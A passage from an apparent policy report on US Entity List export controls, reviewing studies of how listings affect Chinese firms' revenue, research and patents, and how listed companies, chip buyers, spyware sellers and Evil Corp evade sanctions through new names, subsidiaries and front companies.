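Albertson and colleagues found no significant change in the companies' solvency, ability to cover short-term debts, or profit before tax. The profit result is hard to interpret because losses have no logarithm, so loss-making companies presumably dropped out of that comparison. But the overall pattern is plausible. The companies ran down their cash first and were slower to dismiss staff, so they had more employees per yuan of sales than before. Their buildings and equipment showed no significant change.

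Albertson and colleagues suggest three explanations for why a restriction on buying cut revenue so much. The company's products may get worse without American parts, customers may avoid a supplier they now consider risky, or the company may be unable to fill its orders. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

The industry results are the most relevant to AI hardware. Albertson and colleagues used a second method that matched each listed company with similar ones in its own industry. They found that revenue fell in every group of industries, but sooner in electronics and computing. Computer companies also cut staff within a year, while companies in other industries did not on average, and electronics companies' costs rose. However, total assets did not change significantly in either industry. The researchers suggest that state support or cheap domestic finance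 may have protected some of these companies. The groups may also have been too small to show an effect, because the method divided 149 companies among several industries.

### Which companies are missing?

The finding that listed companies stay solvent partly results from how Albertson and colleagues chose their sample. They required three years of accounts after the listing, which excludes any company that collapsed soon afterward. They acknowledge this, and say they could not tell whether a company that disappeared from Orbis had closed or only stopped reporting. Orbis gets many of its accounts from companies that want a credit rating to borrow abroad, so a healthy listed company that turned to Chinese banks might drop out of the data.

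Leaving out failed companies makes listings look less harmful than they are, but another gap could make them look more harmful. The data do not show whether a listed company's owners set up a related company to carry on the business. If they did, and the new company took over some contracts, the listed company's accounts would show a loss of revenue even though the owners had lost nothing. Nobody knows how large either error is, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

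Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found much less shrinkage. They studied manufacturing and information technology companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022, and matched each company affected by a listing with a similar unaffected one. Total assets fell by about 6% in the year of the listing, but this result disappeared when they used Albertson and colleagues' estimator. Total income did not change significantly.

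Three differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Hayakawa and Yang could follow most companies for only about a year after the listing, and Albertson and colleagues also found smaller effects that early. The companies Hayakawa and Yang studied had traded shares, which makes it easier to raise money at home. They also counted every traded company in a listed group as sanctioned, including subsidiaries that the licence requirement didn't cover, which would dilute the average effect. Listings probably do shrink companies, particularly smaller ones without easy access to finance, but a halving of revenue shouldn't be treated as typical.

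### Who replaces the American suppliers?

How much a listing harms a company depends partly on whether it can find other suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper, examines supply relationships before and after BIS put Chinese companies on the Entity List or one of two related lists. American suppliers became more likely to drop the listed customers. They also became more likely to drop other Chinese customers, apparently because they feared those customers would pass goods on to listed companies.

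The listed companies made up for the lost relationships by forming new ones with Chinese suppliers. Revenue and profits also rose at suppliers from outside the United States that already sold to a listed company. Crosignani and colleagues illustrate this substitution with ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the patterns on chips. When the United States restricted sales of American chipmaking technology, Chinese buyers bought more from ASML. The Dutch government restricted those sales only several years later, under heavy American pressure.

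The American suppliers had more trouble finding replacement customers. Crosignani and colleagues saw no sign that the suppliers formed new relationships with customers at home or in allied countries in the three years after a listing. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits, employment and bank lending also fell relative to similar companies, though investment did not change significantly. These losses count against the policy even by its own standard, because some of the lost revenue might have paid for research that kept American technology ahead.

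Counting supplier relationships doesn't show whether the new suppliers were as good as the old ones. A company that replaces a fast American chip with a slower Chinese one has as many suppliers as before but makes worse products. Both sets of results could therefore be right, since the listed companies that Albertson and colleagues studied may have replaced most of their suppliers and still lost sales because the replacements were worse or cost more.

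Customs records from an earlier restriction also suggest that foreign substitutes are often incomplete. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the China Military Catch-All Rule, a 2007 BIS rule that required licences for certain goods if they were headed for military use in China. A draft of the rule covered 77 categories of goods, but BIS dropped 18 of them after public comments. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods before 2007 with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

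The first group's imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Its imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other countries did not fill the gap. Even so, the companies' sales fell by only 3.4%. The companies may have bought from Chinese suppliers, redesigned their products or not needed the restricted goods very much.

The 2007 rule restricted products and named no companies, so an importer that lost access to one component could still buy everything else from America, which a listed company often can't do. This is one reason to expect a listing to reduce a company's sales more than the 2007 rule did.

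### When the state compensates the target

A government can also make up a listed company's losses with public money. The clearest evidence comes from Russia, where Western governments sanctioned many companies after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, but studies of those companies reached opposite conclusions. According to a review by Albertson and colleagues, Ahn and Ludema (2020) found that sanctioned companies lost revenue, assets and employees relative to unsanctioned ones. Nigmatulina (2025) found that sanctions reduced the targets' imports but increased their revenue and capital.

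State support is the main explanation for Nigmatulina's result that sanctioned companies gained while Russia as a whole lost out. The Russian government gave the sanctioned companies more subsidies, contracts and loans. Unsanctioned companies found it harder to borrow, because the sanctioned ones were taking a larger share of domestic credit.

State support for sanctioned companies can distort a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose that the support lets sanctioned companies grow by 5%, and that its cost causes unsanctioned ones to shrink by 5%. The method would show a gain of about 10% from being sanctioned, but roughly half of that would be harm to other companies. The sanctions would have failed to weaken their targets but would still have harmed the country's other companies. That harm counts if the aim is to slow a whole country's progress in AI, but it does little to help stop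 one military supplier.

Most of the Russian companies were on the Treasury's much harsher SDN List, so their government had more to compensate for. But China's government seems to have responded in the same way. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to listed companies rose by about 23% relative to subsidies to similar unlisted companies. The increase was concentrated among companies whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial. Companies whose suppliers got case-by-case review built up inventories instead, probably in case BIS tightened the licensing terms later.

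Subsidies of this size probably couldn't replace much lost revenue. If they started at 2% of a company's revenue, a 23% increase would add less than half a percent of revenue. The rise also lasted only one year, and Hayakawa and Yang doubt that Beijing could keep paying as the number of listed companies grows. However, their figure covers only subsidies, and the state can help a favoured company in larger and less visible ways, such as by telling state-owned firms to buy from it or state banks to lend to it.

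### Do listed companies do more research?

A listed company may lose sales without falling behind in technology. Critics of export controls argue that a company cut off from American inputs has more reason to develop its own, and that the controls therefore speed up the progress they were meant to slow.

Evidence from the 2007 rule gives this argument some support. Liu and colleagues found that companies that had imported the restricted goods increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison group. The number of inventors named on their patents rose by 30.4%. They patented more in technologies both related and unrelated to the restricted goods, which suggests that they were adapting their products as well as copying the missing parts. Private companies accounted for most of the increase, but the sample included too few state-owned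 companies to say much about them.

Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods responded too, filing 361% more patent applications in related technologies. The base was so low that this was an increase of only 0.07 applications per company per year.

The size of these effects is uncertain. BIS chose which goods to drop partly by their military usefulness and by whether China could buy them elsewhere, so the two groups of importers might have developed differently even without the rule. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely on their earlier characteristics, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the increase in patents was. With another method, which needed a smaller sample, the increase in research spending remained significant but the increase in total patents did not. The estimates remained positive, so the rule probably did encourage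 research.

The data on research spending and patents also end in 2013. The restrictions covered a narrow set of goods, and importers kept their access to most American technology, including the tools and software they needed to do research. A company on the Entity List today may not have access to those tools and software.

Studies disagree about whether companies innovate more after they are listed. Shen and colleagues (2024) studied Chinese high-tech companies between 2007 and 2020 and, according to Hayakawa and Yang, found more innovation after a listing. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion and also found gains across the listed companies' industries. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a listing raised research intensity by 16.58% in the following year, partly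 through government subsidies, but found little or even a negative effect on research output.

Research intensity can be misleading. It is research spending divided by the size of the company, usually its total assets or sales, so it can rise when the company shrinks, even if research spending does not grow. If a company has assets of 100 million yuan and spends 6 million a year on research, its intensity is 6%. If its assets fall to 70 million after a listing and it spends the same amount on research, its intensity rises by 43%, to 8.6%.

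Hayakawa and Yang looked at the spending itself and found no significant change after a listing. They suggest that earlier studies may have found increases in spending relative to assets because assets fell. But they estimate that assets fell by only about 6%, which would raise the ratio by a little over 6%, too little to fully explain a rise of more than 16%. Some companies in the earlier studies may therefore have spent more. Hayakawa and Yang also warn that those studies mostly covered years before 2018, when American controls worked differently and the Entity List contained far fewer Chinese companies.

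The most careful study of patenting by listed companies points to a decline. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) identified 182 listed Chinese firms in a global patent database. They compared the firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patenting records. Patent applications fell by 9.9% after a listing. The fall was 14.0% when the researchers gave more weight to often-cited patents, so the quality of the listed firms' patents also declined somewhat.

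The cause seems to have been the loss of American collaborators. The entire decline came from firms that had patented jointly with inventors in the United States before they were listed. Firms with no such partners patented at least as much as before. Listed firms in general started working less with Americans and more with inventors in richer Asian economies, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The firms with the largest stocks of good patents also suffered less, as did firms in sectors where China was already close to the technological frontier.

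Those differences may explain part of the disagreement between studies. A listing probably hurts research most at companies that learned from American partners, and may even encourage it at companies that relied on their own staff and bought American parts. The average effect a study finds would then depend on how many of each kind are in its sample.

The effects of export controls may also change over time. In *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, Yu, Wang and Zhang studied publicly traded Chinese companies from 2010 to 2017. They found that export controls reduced innovation in the short term, partly because companies had to use lower-quality imports and had less money for research. In the long run, the controls pushed companies to spend more on their own research.

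Research can also move within a business group. He and Lyu (2025), as summarised by Albertson and colleagues, found that innovation rose at companies whose sister companies BIS had listed. If a group shifts its engineers from the listed company to an unlisted one, the listed company's patents will fall even if the group's do not. Cao and colleagues tried to include affiliates, but only those they could connect to a name on the list. Their estimated decline may therefore overstate the whole group's loss.

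But Cao and colleagues also found that patenting fell among unlisted Chinese firms working in the same technologies as important listed ones. Other firms that built on those technologies also patented less, while firms that supplied the underlying ideas patented slightly more. These changes are hard to add up, so the effect on China's total innovation could differ from the effect on the average listed company.

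### What can patents show about capability?

A patent application shows that a company thought an invention was worth protecting, but not that the invention works well or that the company can manufacture it. Chinese authorities have at times paid companies to file patents, so these payments could explain some of the increase after a restriction. Counting citations partly corrects for this by giving less weight to patents that nobody builds on. Liu and colleagues also found that patents approved by Chinese examiners rose after 2007, which makes it unlikely that companies were simply filing worthless applications or copying foreign patents.

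Patents also suit some technologies better than others. A maker of chip machinery will usually patent its designs, but an AI developer has less reason to patent a training method, because a competitor could use it undetected in a private data centre. Many developers keep such methods secret, and others publish them in papers or release the models. A study of patents could therefore miss most of what a listed AI developer has achieved, and benchmark results are a better guide.

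Patents can also indicate how much Chinese inventors still depend on American knowledge. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) links 6.4 million Chinese patents to earlier scientific papers that used the same technical phrases. In 2000, 1% of the linked phrases appeared in papers produced in China and 32% in papers produced in the United States. By 2025, the Chinese share had risen to 26% and the American share had fallen to 17%. The Chinese share was also larger than the American share for AI and semiconductor patents.

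A shared phrase doesn't prove that the inventor learned the idea from a Chinese paper. China also still depends on older foreign ideas. The United States originated 41% of the phrases that had been in use for more than ten years, and China originated 3%. But these older ideas are already published, so a listing can't cut off access to them. Among newer phrases, China originated 46% and the United States 12%. If these figures are roughly right, losing American collaborators probably does less damage now than it did to the companies that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019.

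The effect of political tension on knowledge flows also seems to vary widely by field. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 39,000 narrow technology fields from 2015 to 2020, measuring knowledge flows by how often companies in China or the United States applied for patents in the other country. Friction between the two countries, of which listings were only one part, significantly reduced these applications in a limited number of fields. Those fields tended to rely heavily on basic science, and China tended to be close behind the United States in them. Both are true of much of AI. But companies file patents abroad mainly because they want to sell there, so a fall in applications may reflect lost markets more than lost knowledge.

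### Can a company shrink and still advance?

A company that loses revenue can maintain its research by spending a larger share of its remaining revenue on it. Suppose it would have had revenue of 1 billion yuan without a listing and spent 10% of it, or 100 million, on research. If the listing leaves it with 560 million, it can still spend 100 million by raising the share to about 18%. Hayakawa and Yang found that research spending held steady, and Albertson and colleagues found that companies were slow to cut staff. Both findings suggest that many listed companies try to do something like this.

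Huawei is the best-known case. According to Hayakawa and Yang, its research spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 131.6 billion in 2019, the year BIS listed it, and to 161.5 billion in 2022, even though the sanctions badly hurt its sales and profits. The listing may not have caused this increase, because Huawei's research budget had already been growing by about 19% a year between 2015 and 2018. Growth jumped to 30% in 2019, then slowed to about 7% a year. Without the listing, Huawei might have spent even more by 2022, although one company's history can't settle that.

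Spending the same amount also doesn't guarantee the same progress. Engineers with slower chips or older design software get fewer results from each yuan, and some of the research may go into recreating parts that the company used to buy. A company that spends three years developing a replacement for an American component gains a new capability, but it may still be further behind its foreign competitors than when it started, because they spent those years on something new.

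Listed companies in the Albertson sample also held roughly 40% to 50% less cash than they otherwise would have, which makes it harder to keep funding research through several bad years. This matters most for companies that pay for research out of sales, as most established chip and equipment makers do. Young AI developers often rely on investors instead, so lost sales may matter less to them than the price and quality of the computing power they can still get.

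## Do listed companies return under other names?

A listing reduces a company's supply of computing power only if sellers know they are selling to that company. Exporters screen customers mainly by name, so a listed company has a reason to buy under a different one. Some companies have done this, and others appear to have had partners do it for them. A listing can still hurt such a company, because buying this way is usually slower and more expensive. The harm depends largely on how quickly the government notices.

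### New names and new subsidiaries

Tenco Technology Company, a distributor of electronic components with addresses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong, changed its name after it was listed. According to Iran Watch's *Tenco Technology Company Ltd* (2019), BIS put Tenco on the Entity List in May 2019 for trying to buy American goods that would support Iran's weapons programmes. Koren and Spicher (2026) report in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that Tenco renamed itself in 2022 and again in 2024, choosing names with no apparent connection to the old one. BIS amended the entry both times.

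A listed company remains listed when it changes its name, so exporters still need a licence to supply it. But until BIS updates the entry, an exporter may not realise the company is listed and may ship goods to it without a licence.

A listing traditionally didn't cover separately incorporated subsidiaries, so a listed company could set up a new one that could legally buy what its parent could not. In October 2023, BIS listed Shanghai Biren Technology, which designs AI chips, and more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries. Kharon, which sells data for screening business partners, found that Biren then formed two more, both of which registered chip design as part of their business. About a year and a half later, neither faced any American restrictions.

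Kharon found a similar case at Zhipu, the AI developer that BIS listed in January 2025. About five weeks later, Zhipu set up a wholly owned subsidiary in Zhejiang province to develop AI software, with paid-in capital of 450 million yuan (about $63 million). The two companies share some leaders.

None of this shows that the subsidiaries bought American goods for their parents. Companies set up subsidiaries for many ordinary reasons. In early March 2025, Zhipu announced an investment from state-backed funds in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang. Chinese local governments often want the companies they fund to open a local business, which would explain the timing just as well.

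The subsidiaries were also of limited use to their parents. Country-wide controls already covered advanced AI chips, so the subsidiaries mainly had easier access to less advanced goods, such as ordinary servers, spare parts and some software. These goods might help Biren design chips, but they wouldn't give Zhipu a modern training cluster.

A listed company can also act through its existing subsidiaries. BIS listed Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that Inspur had used some of them to get around the parent's listing.

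Sometimes former staff of a listed company start a new company that the listed one doesn't own. BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker with military customers, in June 2019. Some of its former executives then formed Nettrix, which soon became one of China's largest makers of AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes how Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft did business with Nettrix without breaking American law. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, nearly six years after Sugon.

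Nettrix may have been a front for Sugon, or a real competitor whose founders saw that Sugon's customers needed a new supplier. The difference matters a great deal for Sugon, which would lose business to a competitor, but much less for the spread of AI capabilities, because China had about as many AI servers either way.

### Buying through someone else

A listed company can also buy through a company that has no visible connection to it. The largest known case probably involves Huawei. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, after BIS extended the direct-product rule for listed companies to cover chips made to Huawei's designs. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC. Reuters reported that the chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, an unlisted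 Chinese designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS listed the company in January 2025. Sophgo denies ever having a business relationship with Huawei.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told him TSMC made more than two million of these chips and that all of them had reached Huawei. Each of Huawei's best AI processors of that generation uses two, so this would be enough for about a million processors. If the officials were right, one undetected buyer undid much of what the listing had achieved against Huawei's AI business. Until then, the listing had worked in the sense that TSMC refused orders placed in Huawei's own name.

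Other buyers use small trading companies that may exist only for a few deals. The New York Times investigation found sales ranging from a few hundred AI chips to one $103 million transaction. The buyers included state-owned companies and listed companies that work with China's defence industry. Manufacturers usually know their immediate customers, but tracking every server through several resellers would be expensive and might drive away legitimate buyers.

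Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, is the most prominent recent suspect. It was once a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 after seeing signs that it might be diverting chips. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. That same month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

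BIS listed Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after the inspection and roughly two to three years after the investigation began. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that the listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, on the grounds that they pose a "significant risk" of diverting advanced chips. BIS did not state that any of them had diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that police in Singapore had found no offence by mid-November, though investigations continue.

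Screening by name is unreliable. An exporter searching for "Megaspeed" would not find MSFusion, Speedmatrix or Swiftdata, which are among the seven names. BIS had to identify and name each company separately.

The listing also came after Nvidia, the most important supplier, had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. It could therefore add little, although it may have blocked purchases of servers and other equipment from elsewhere. There was some doubt about whether it covered foreign-made chips. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes a BIS spokesperson, Thomas Wackman, as saying that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful even if they were made outside the United States. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned this because BIS had left out the footnote that usually extends a listing to foreign-made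 goods. BIS replied that its general chip rules already covered them.

Nobody has shown that Megaspeed was a listed company under another name. If the suspicions are correct, the case is better evidence about evasion of country-wide controls than about evasion of the Entity List.

The Commerce and Justice departments have counted 17 defendants in six investigations since January 2025 over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers leave few records, and researchers have to guess how many shipments never become public.

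These figures include chips for universities and start-ups that have never been on any list. They would probably be almost as high if BIS removed every Chinese company from the Entity List, because the country-wide controls would still give buyers a reason to smuggle.

### How quickly would BIS need to act?

Catching a front company helps less if its owner can quickly replace it. A simple model shows how much the timing matters. Suppose that a listed company buys everything through one front at a time. Each front works until BIS lists it, and the company then needs some time to set up another. The share of the time during which supplies flow is:

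working time ÷ (working time + replacement time)

As a hypothetical example, a front company that works for 24 months and takes two months to replace would keep supplies flowing for 24 out of every 26 months, or 92% of the time. If BIS listed each front after two months, supplies would flow only 50% of the time.

| Months before BIS lists a front | Months to replace it | Share of the time that supplies flow | Fronts needed per year |
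|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 92% | 0.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 86% | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 3 |

Most of the effect comes from acting very quickly. Cutting the delay from 24 months to 12 reduces the flow by only six percentage points, but cutting it from six months to two reduces it by 25.

In the known cases, BIS has been closer to the top of the table. It listed Inspur's subsidiaries two years after their parent, and Nettrix nearly six years after Sugon. These cases may be unusually slow, since a front that BIS catches within weeks attracts little attention. But from October 2025 to at least late June 2026, BIS added nobody to the Entity List. Koren and Spicher calculate that it had made additions every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024. During the pause, a new front had no risk of being listed, although its owners could still face prosecution.

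The model may also overstate how much losing a front disrupts a buyer. A careful buyer would set up the next front before BIS listed the current one, so supplies would never stop. It could also run several at once. Suppose it has three fronts, each working half the time and able to handle all its orders. If BIS catches them independently, all three are out of action only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of the time. BIS can counter this by finding the whole network and listing all the fronts at once, as it tried to do with Megaspeed.

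Fast listing would still raise the buyer's costs. Suppose a front costs $2 million to set up and buys $10 million of goods a month. If it is listed after 24 months, it has bought $240 million of goods, and the set-up cost adds less than 1% to the price. If it is listed after two months, it has bought $20 million, and the set-up cost adds 10%. Resellers and smugglers would also want more money for the risk. A well-funded AI developer might pay the extra 10% without much trouble, but a company that sells cheap servers on thin margins probably couldn't.

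AI chips are harder to control this way than spare parts because a data centre can use the same chips for years, while a factory that needs a regular supply of parts suffers from every interruption. The $103 million deal reportedly involved more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Once a front company has delivered one such order, the buyer has the chips, even if the company disappears and BIS lists it the next day.

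Front companies are less useful for the largest purchases. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, with matching network equipment and technical support, and an order of that size is hard to hide. Splitting it among many small buyers takes longer and may leave the developer with a mix of chips that work less well together. Listings could therefore delay a large training cluster even while smaller quantities still get through. For the advanced chips themselves, though, the country-wide controls would cause most of that delay.

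### What the affiliates rule was meant to fix

BIS introduced the affiliates rule to stop listed companies from escaping restrictions through their subsidiaries. The rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extended listings to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the text of the rule, explains that listed companies could create new foreign companies to deceive exporters, and that BIS then had to spend considerable time finding those companies and adding them one by one. BIS borrowed the 50% threshold from the Treasury, which has long used it for the SDN List.

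The rule added up the stakes of different listed owners. If one listed company owned 30% of a business and another owned 25%, their combined stake was 55% and the rule applied. If the two owners' entries carried different licensing terms, the business was subject to the stricter ones.

The restrictions also passed down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned 60% of a holding company that owned 50% of a server maker, the rule would cover both businesses, even though the listed company's economic interest in the server maker would be only 30%. The holding company would be restricted because of its owner, and its own 50% stake would then extend the restrictions to the server maker.

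Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule added controls on about 20,000 companies in China alone. That is about 16 for each of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies in the MITRE study of company finances. Many were presumably ordinary businesses, such as property managers or local sales offices, that nobody had set up to evade controls. BIS let them apply for an exemption, but the restrictions applied unless the End-User Review Committee granted one.

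On paper, the rule would have cut a new subsidiary's working time in the replacement model to zero. Biren's two new subsidiaries and Zhipu's wholly owned one would have been restricted from the day the rule took effect. But the government's screening list would no longer include every restricted company, so BIS made exporters responsible for finding out who owned their customers. Ownership records are often incomplete, and an exporter that couldn't establish how much of a customer a listed company owned had to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an applicable exception before shipping.

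The rule would have done much less about other kinds of evasion:

| Who makes the purchase | Example | Did the original listing cover it? | Would the affiliates rule have added anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same company under a new name | Tenco | Yes | No |
| A subsidiary owned 50% or more | Biren's new subsidiaries | No, unless it was buying for its parent | Yes |
| A company in which a listed one has a smaller stake | A joint venture owned 49% | No, unless it was buying for the listed company | Only a warning to exporters |
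| A company founded by former executives | Nettrix | No, unless it was buying for the listed company | No, unless listed companies owned at least half |
| An unrelated trading company | A reseller that closes after a few deals | Only if it was buying for the listed company | No |

A listed company that owned 51% of a subsidiary could easily get it below the 50% threshold by selling 2% to a friendly investor, and still keep effective control. BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake, or directors in common with a listed company, as a red flag, and it could still list such a company individually. It also asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold would have covered many more innocent companies, and even a 1% threshold wouldn't have covered a trader with no listed owner.

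There is almost no evidence of how well the rule worked. BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade truce with China. A temporary licence had allowed some sales to newly covered affiliates for the first 60 days, and the suspension began before that licence was due to expire. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

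### What happened to listed spyware companies?

All these cases involve companies that wanted to buy hardware. The closest precedent for listing suppliers of a digital capability is the listing of companies that sell commercial spyware, which lets governments break into phones and computers. Like AI models, spyware is easy to deliver across borders, and much of its value comes from a fairly small group of skilled engineers.

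BIS listed two Israeli sellers, NSO Group and Candiru, in November 2021 because foreign governments had used their products to target officials, journalists and activists. Later that month, the credit-rating agency Moody's downgraded NSO and warned that it might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022, the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected, and NSO cut about 100 jobs.

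NSO was still financially weak three years later. According to a May 2025 TechCrunch report, its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified in a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp that the company had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, and had only $5.1 million in the bank in 2024. But it was still selling spyware and spending heavily on research.

The listing was only one of NSO's problems. In July 2021, an international group of newspapers published reports on how governments used its spyware. Apple sued the company in November 2021, the same month as the listing, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries where its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. Losing those markets would have hurt NSO even without the listing. The listing itself probably had its clearest effect on NSO's financing and the attempted sale to L3Harris, because lenders and buyers could see from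 it that the American government strongly opposed the company.

NSO changed owners but kept its name. In October 2025, it confirmed to TechCrunch that a group of American investors had put in tens of millions of dollars and acquired control. The change did not in itself take NSO off the Entity List, but American owners might be better able to argue for its removal.

Candiru comes closer to returning under another name. Before the listing, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that Candiru had changed its registered name several times. In 2025, an American investment firm, Integrity Partners, reportedly bought its business for about $30 million and moved the assets into a new company. That August, the security firm Recorded Future reported that some of the computer infrastructure behind Candiru's spyware still appeared to be active. The affiliates rule wouldn't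 have covered the new company just for buying Candiru's assets, because the company's owner was not on the list.

Intellexa, which sells spyware called Predator, faced harsher measures. It operated through companies in several European countries, and BIS listed four of them in July 2023. In March 2024, the Treasury put Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and several associated people and companies on the SDN List. Recorded Future saw Predator activity decline after the sanctions and earlier public exposure, but in June 2025 it reported new infrastructure and signs of a customer in Mozambique. In December 2025, the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its list but kept Dilian on it.

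This pattern is common in the spyware industry. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) draws on a database of spyware companies from 1992 to 2024. It found that sellers regularly opened subsidiaries in other countries to get around export restrictions, and that founders and staff often reappeared at new companies after their old ones attracted attention. It recommends tracking company officers and owners as well as company names. That might have caught Nettrix sooner, but it would also put former employees under suspicion for having worked at a listed company.

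The spyware cases suggest that a listing can seriously weaken a supplier without removing its product from the market. A listing would probably hurt a Chinese AI developer less. NSO depended on foreign lenders and on a home government that was close to the United States and willing to restrict the company's exports. Chinese developers can raise money from domestic investors, and the Chinese government wants them to succeed.

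Unlike spyware companies, AI developers can also publish their work for anyone to download, and people can keep using a published model even if its developer goes out of business. NSO has to keep its methods secret, because phone makers will fix the weaknesses it exploits once they learn about them.

### Evil Corp and the price of hiding

Evil Corp, a Russian criminal group, managed to hide after it was listed, but hiding was a heavy burden. The Treasury put the group on the SDN List in December 2019 for stealing more than $100 million from banks and their customers. By then, the group was also earning money from ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. American companies generally can't legally pay anyone on the SDN List, so the sanctions threatened the group's income.

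Evil Corp responded by repeatedly changing the names of its tools. Security researchers linked it to ransomware called WastedLocker, Hades, PhoenixLocker and Macaw, among others. If a victim didn't know who had attacked it, the victim or its insurer might still pay. In March 2021, the American insurer CNA Financial was attacked with PhoenixLocker and reportedly paid $40 million. CNA said the attackers, whom it called Phoenix, were not under sanctions, although researchers saw strong similarities between PhoenixLocker and Evil Corp's earlier software.

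Researchers kept recognising Evil Corp's new tools because the group reused code and methods. In June 2022, the security firm Mandiant reported that hackers it linked to Evil Corp had begun using LockBit, a ransomware service that many unrelated criminals rented. This made attribution much harder and let the group keep collecting money, but it gave up control over its own tools, and LockBit usually took about a fifth of each ransom.

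Britain's National Crime Agency concluded in 2024 that the sanctions had damaged Evil Corp's brand, made it harder for the group to collect ransoms and forced its members to change how they worked. The agency had helped to pursue Evil Corp, so it was partly judging its own side's efforts, but the group's behaviour supports its view, because the members wouldn't have kept rebuilding their software and sharing their income if the listing hadn't hurt them. The attacks continued, though, and in October 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed further sanctions on people linked to the group.

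Evil Corp, like a listed chip buyer, needed someone else to agree to a transaction and could get that agreement by hiding its identity. But a ransomware victim may be losing millions of dollars a day, which gives it a strong reason not to check carefully who it is paying. A large chip supplier can afford to lose one suspicious sale, and Nvidia refused to sell to Megaspeed long before BIS listed it. A small reseller that makes a large profit on every server may be more willing to overlook who the buyer is.

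## What does a listing tell suppliers, investors and governments?

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year before BIS listed the company. Other businesses also avoid risk by turning away customers they could legally serve, which is called over-compliance. A public listing encourages this because it warns banks, universities and shareholders as well as exporters.

A listing can also help a company in China, because Chinese officials and lenders may conclude that a company is worth supporting if the US government thinks its technology is dangerous. The harm from a listing therefore depends partly on whether the company relies more on people abroad or at home.

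### Why do third parties go further than the law?

Dropping a customer is often cheaper than finding out what the law allows. In an invented example, a bank earns $20,000 a year from a trading company and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that serving it will lead to a $50 million penalty. The expected penalty is $50,000, so the bank closes the account. Lawyers might be able to show that the business is legal, but could easily charge more than $20,000. A customer worth $20 million a year would get a proper review. Over-compliance is therefore likely to hurt small companies most.

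The best-known example is the US Treasury's action against Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau that handled North Korean money. According to *Estimating the Boundaries of Economic Coercion in the US-China Relationship* (Kalyanpur, Newman and Zhang, 2021), depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and banks in Singapore, Hong Kong and elsewhere closed or froze North Korean accounts, although the United States had not required them to. Officials couldn't easily stop this over-compliance. When Washington agreed two years later to return the frozen money, no bank wanted to process the payment.

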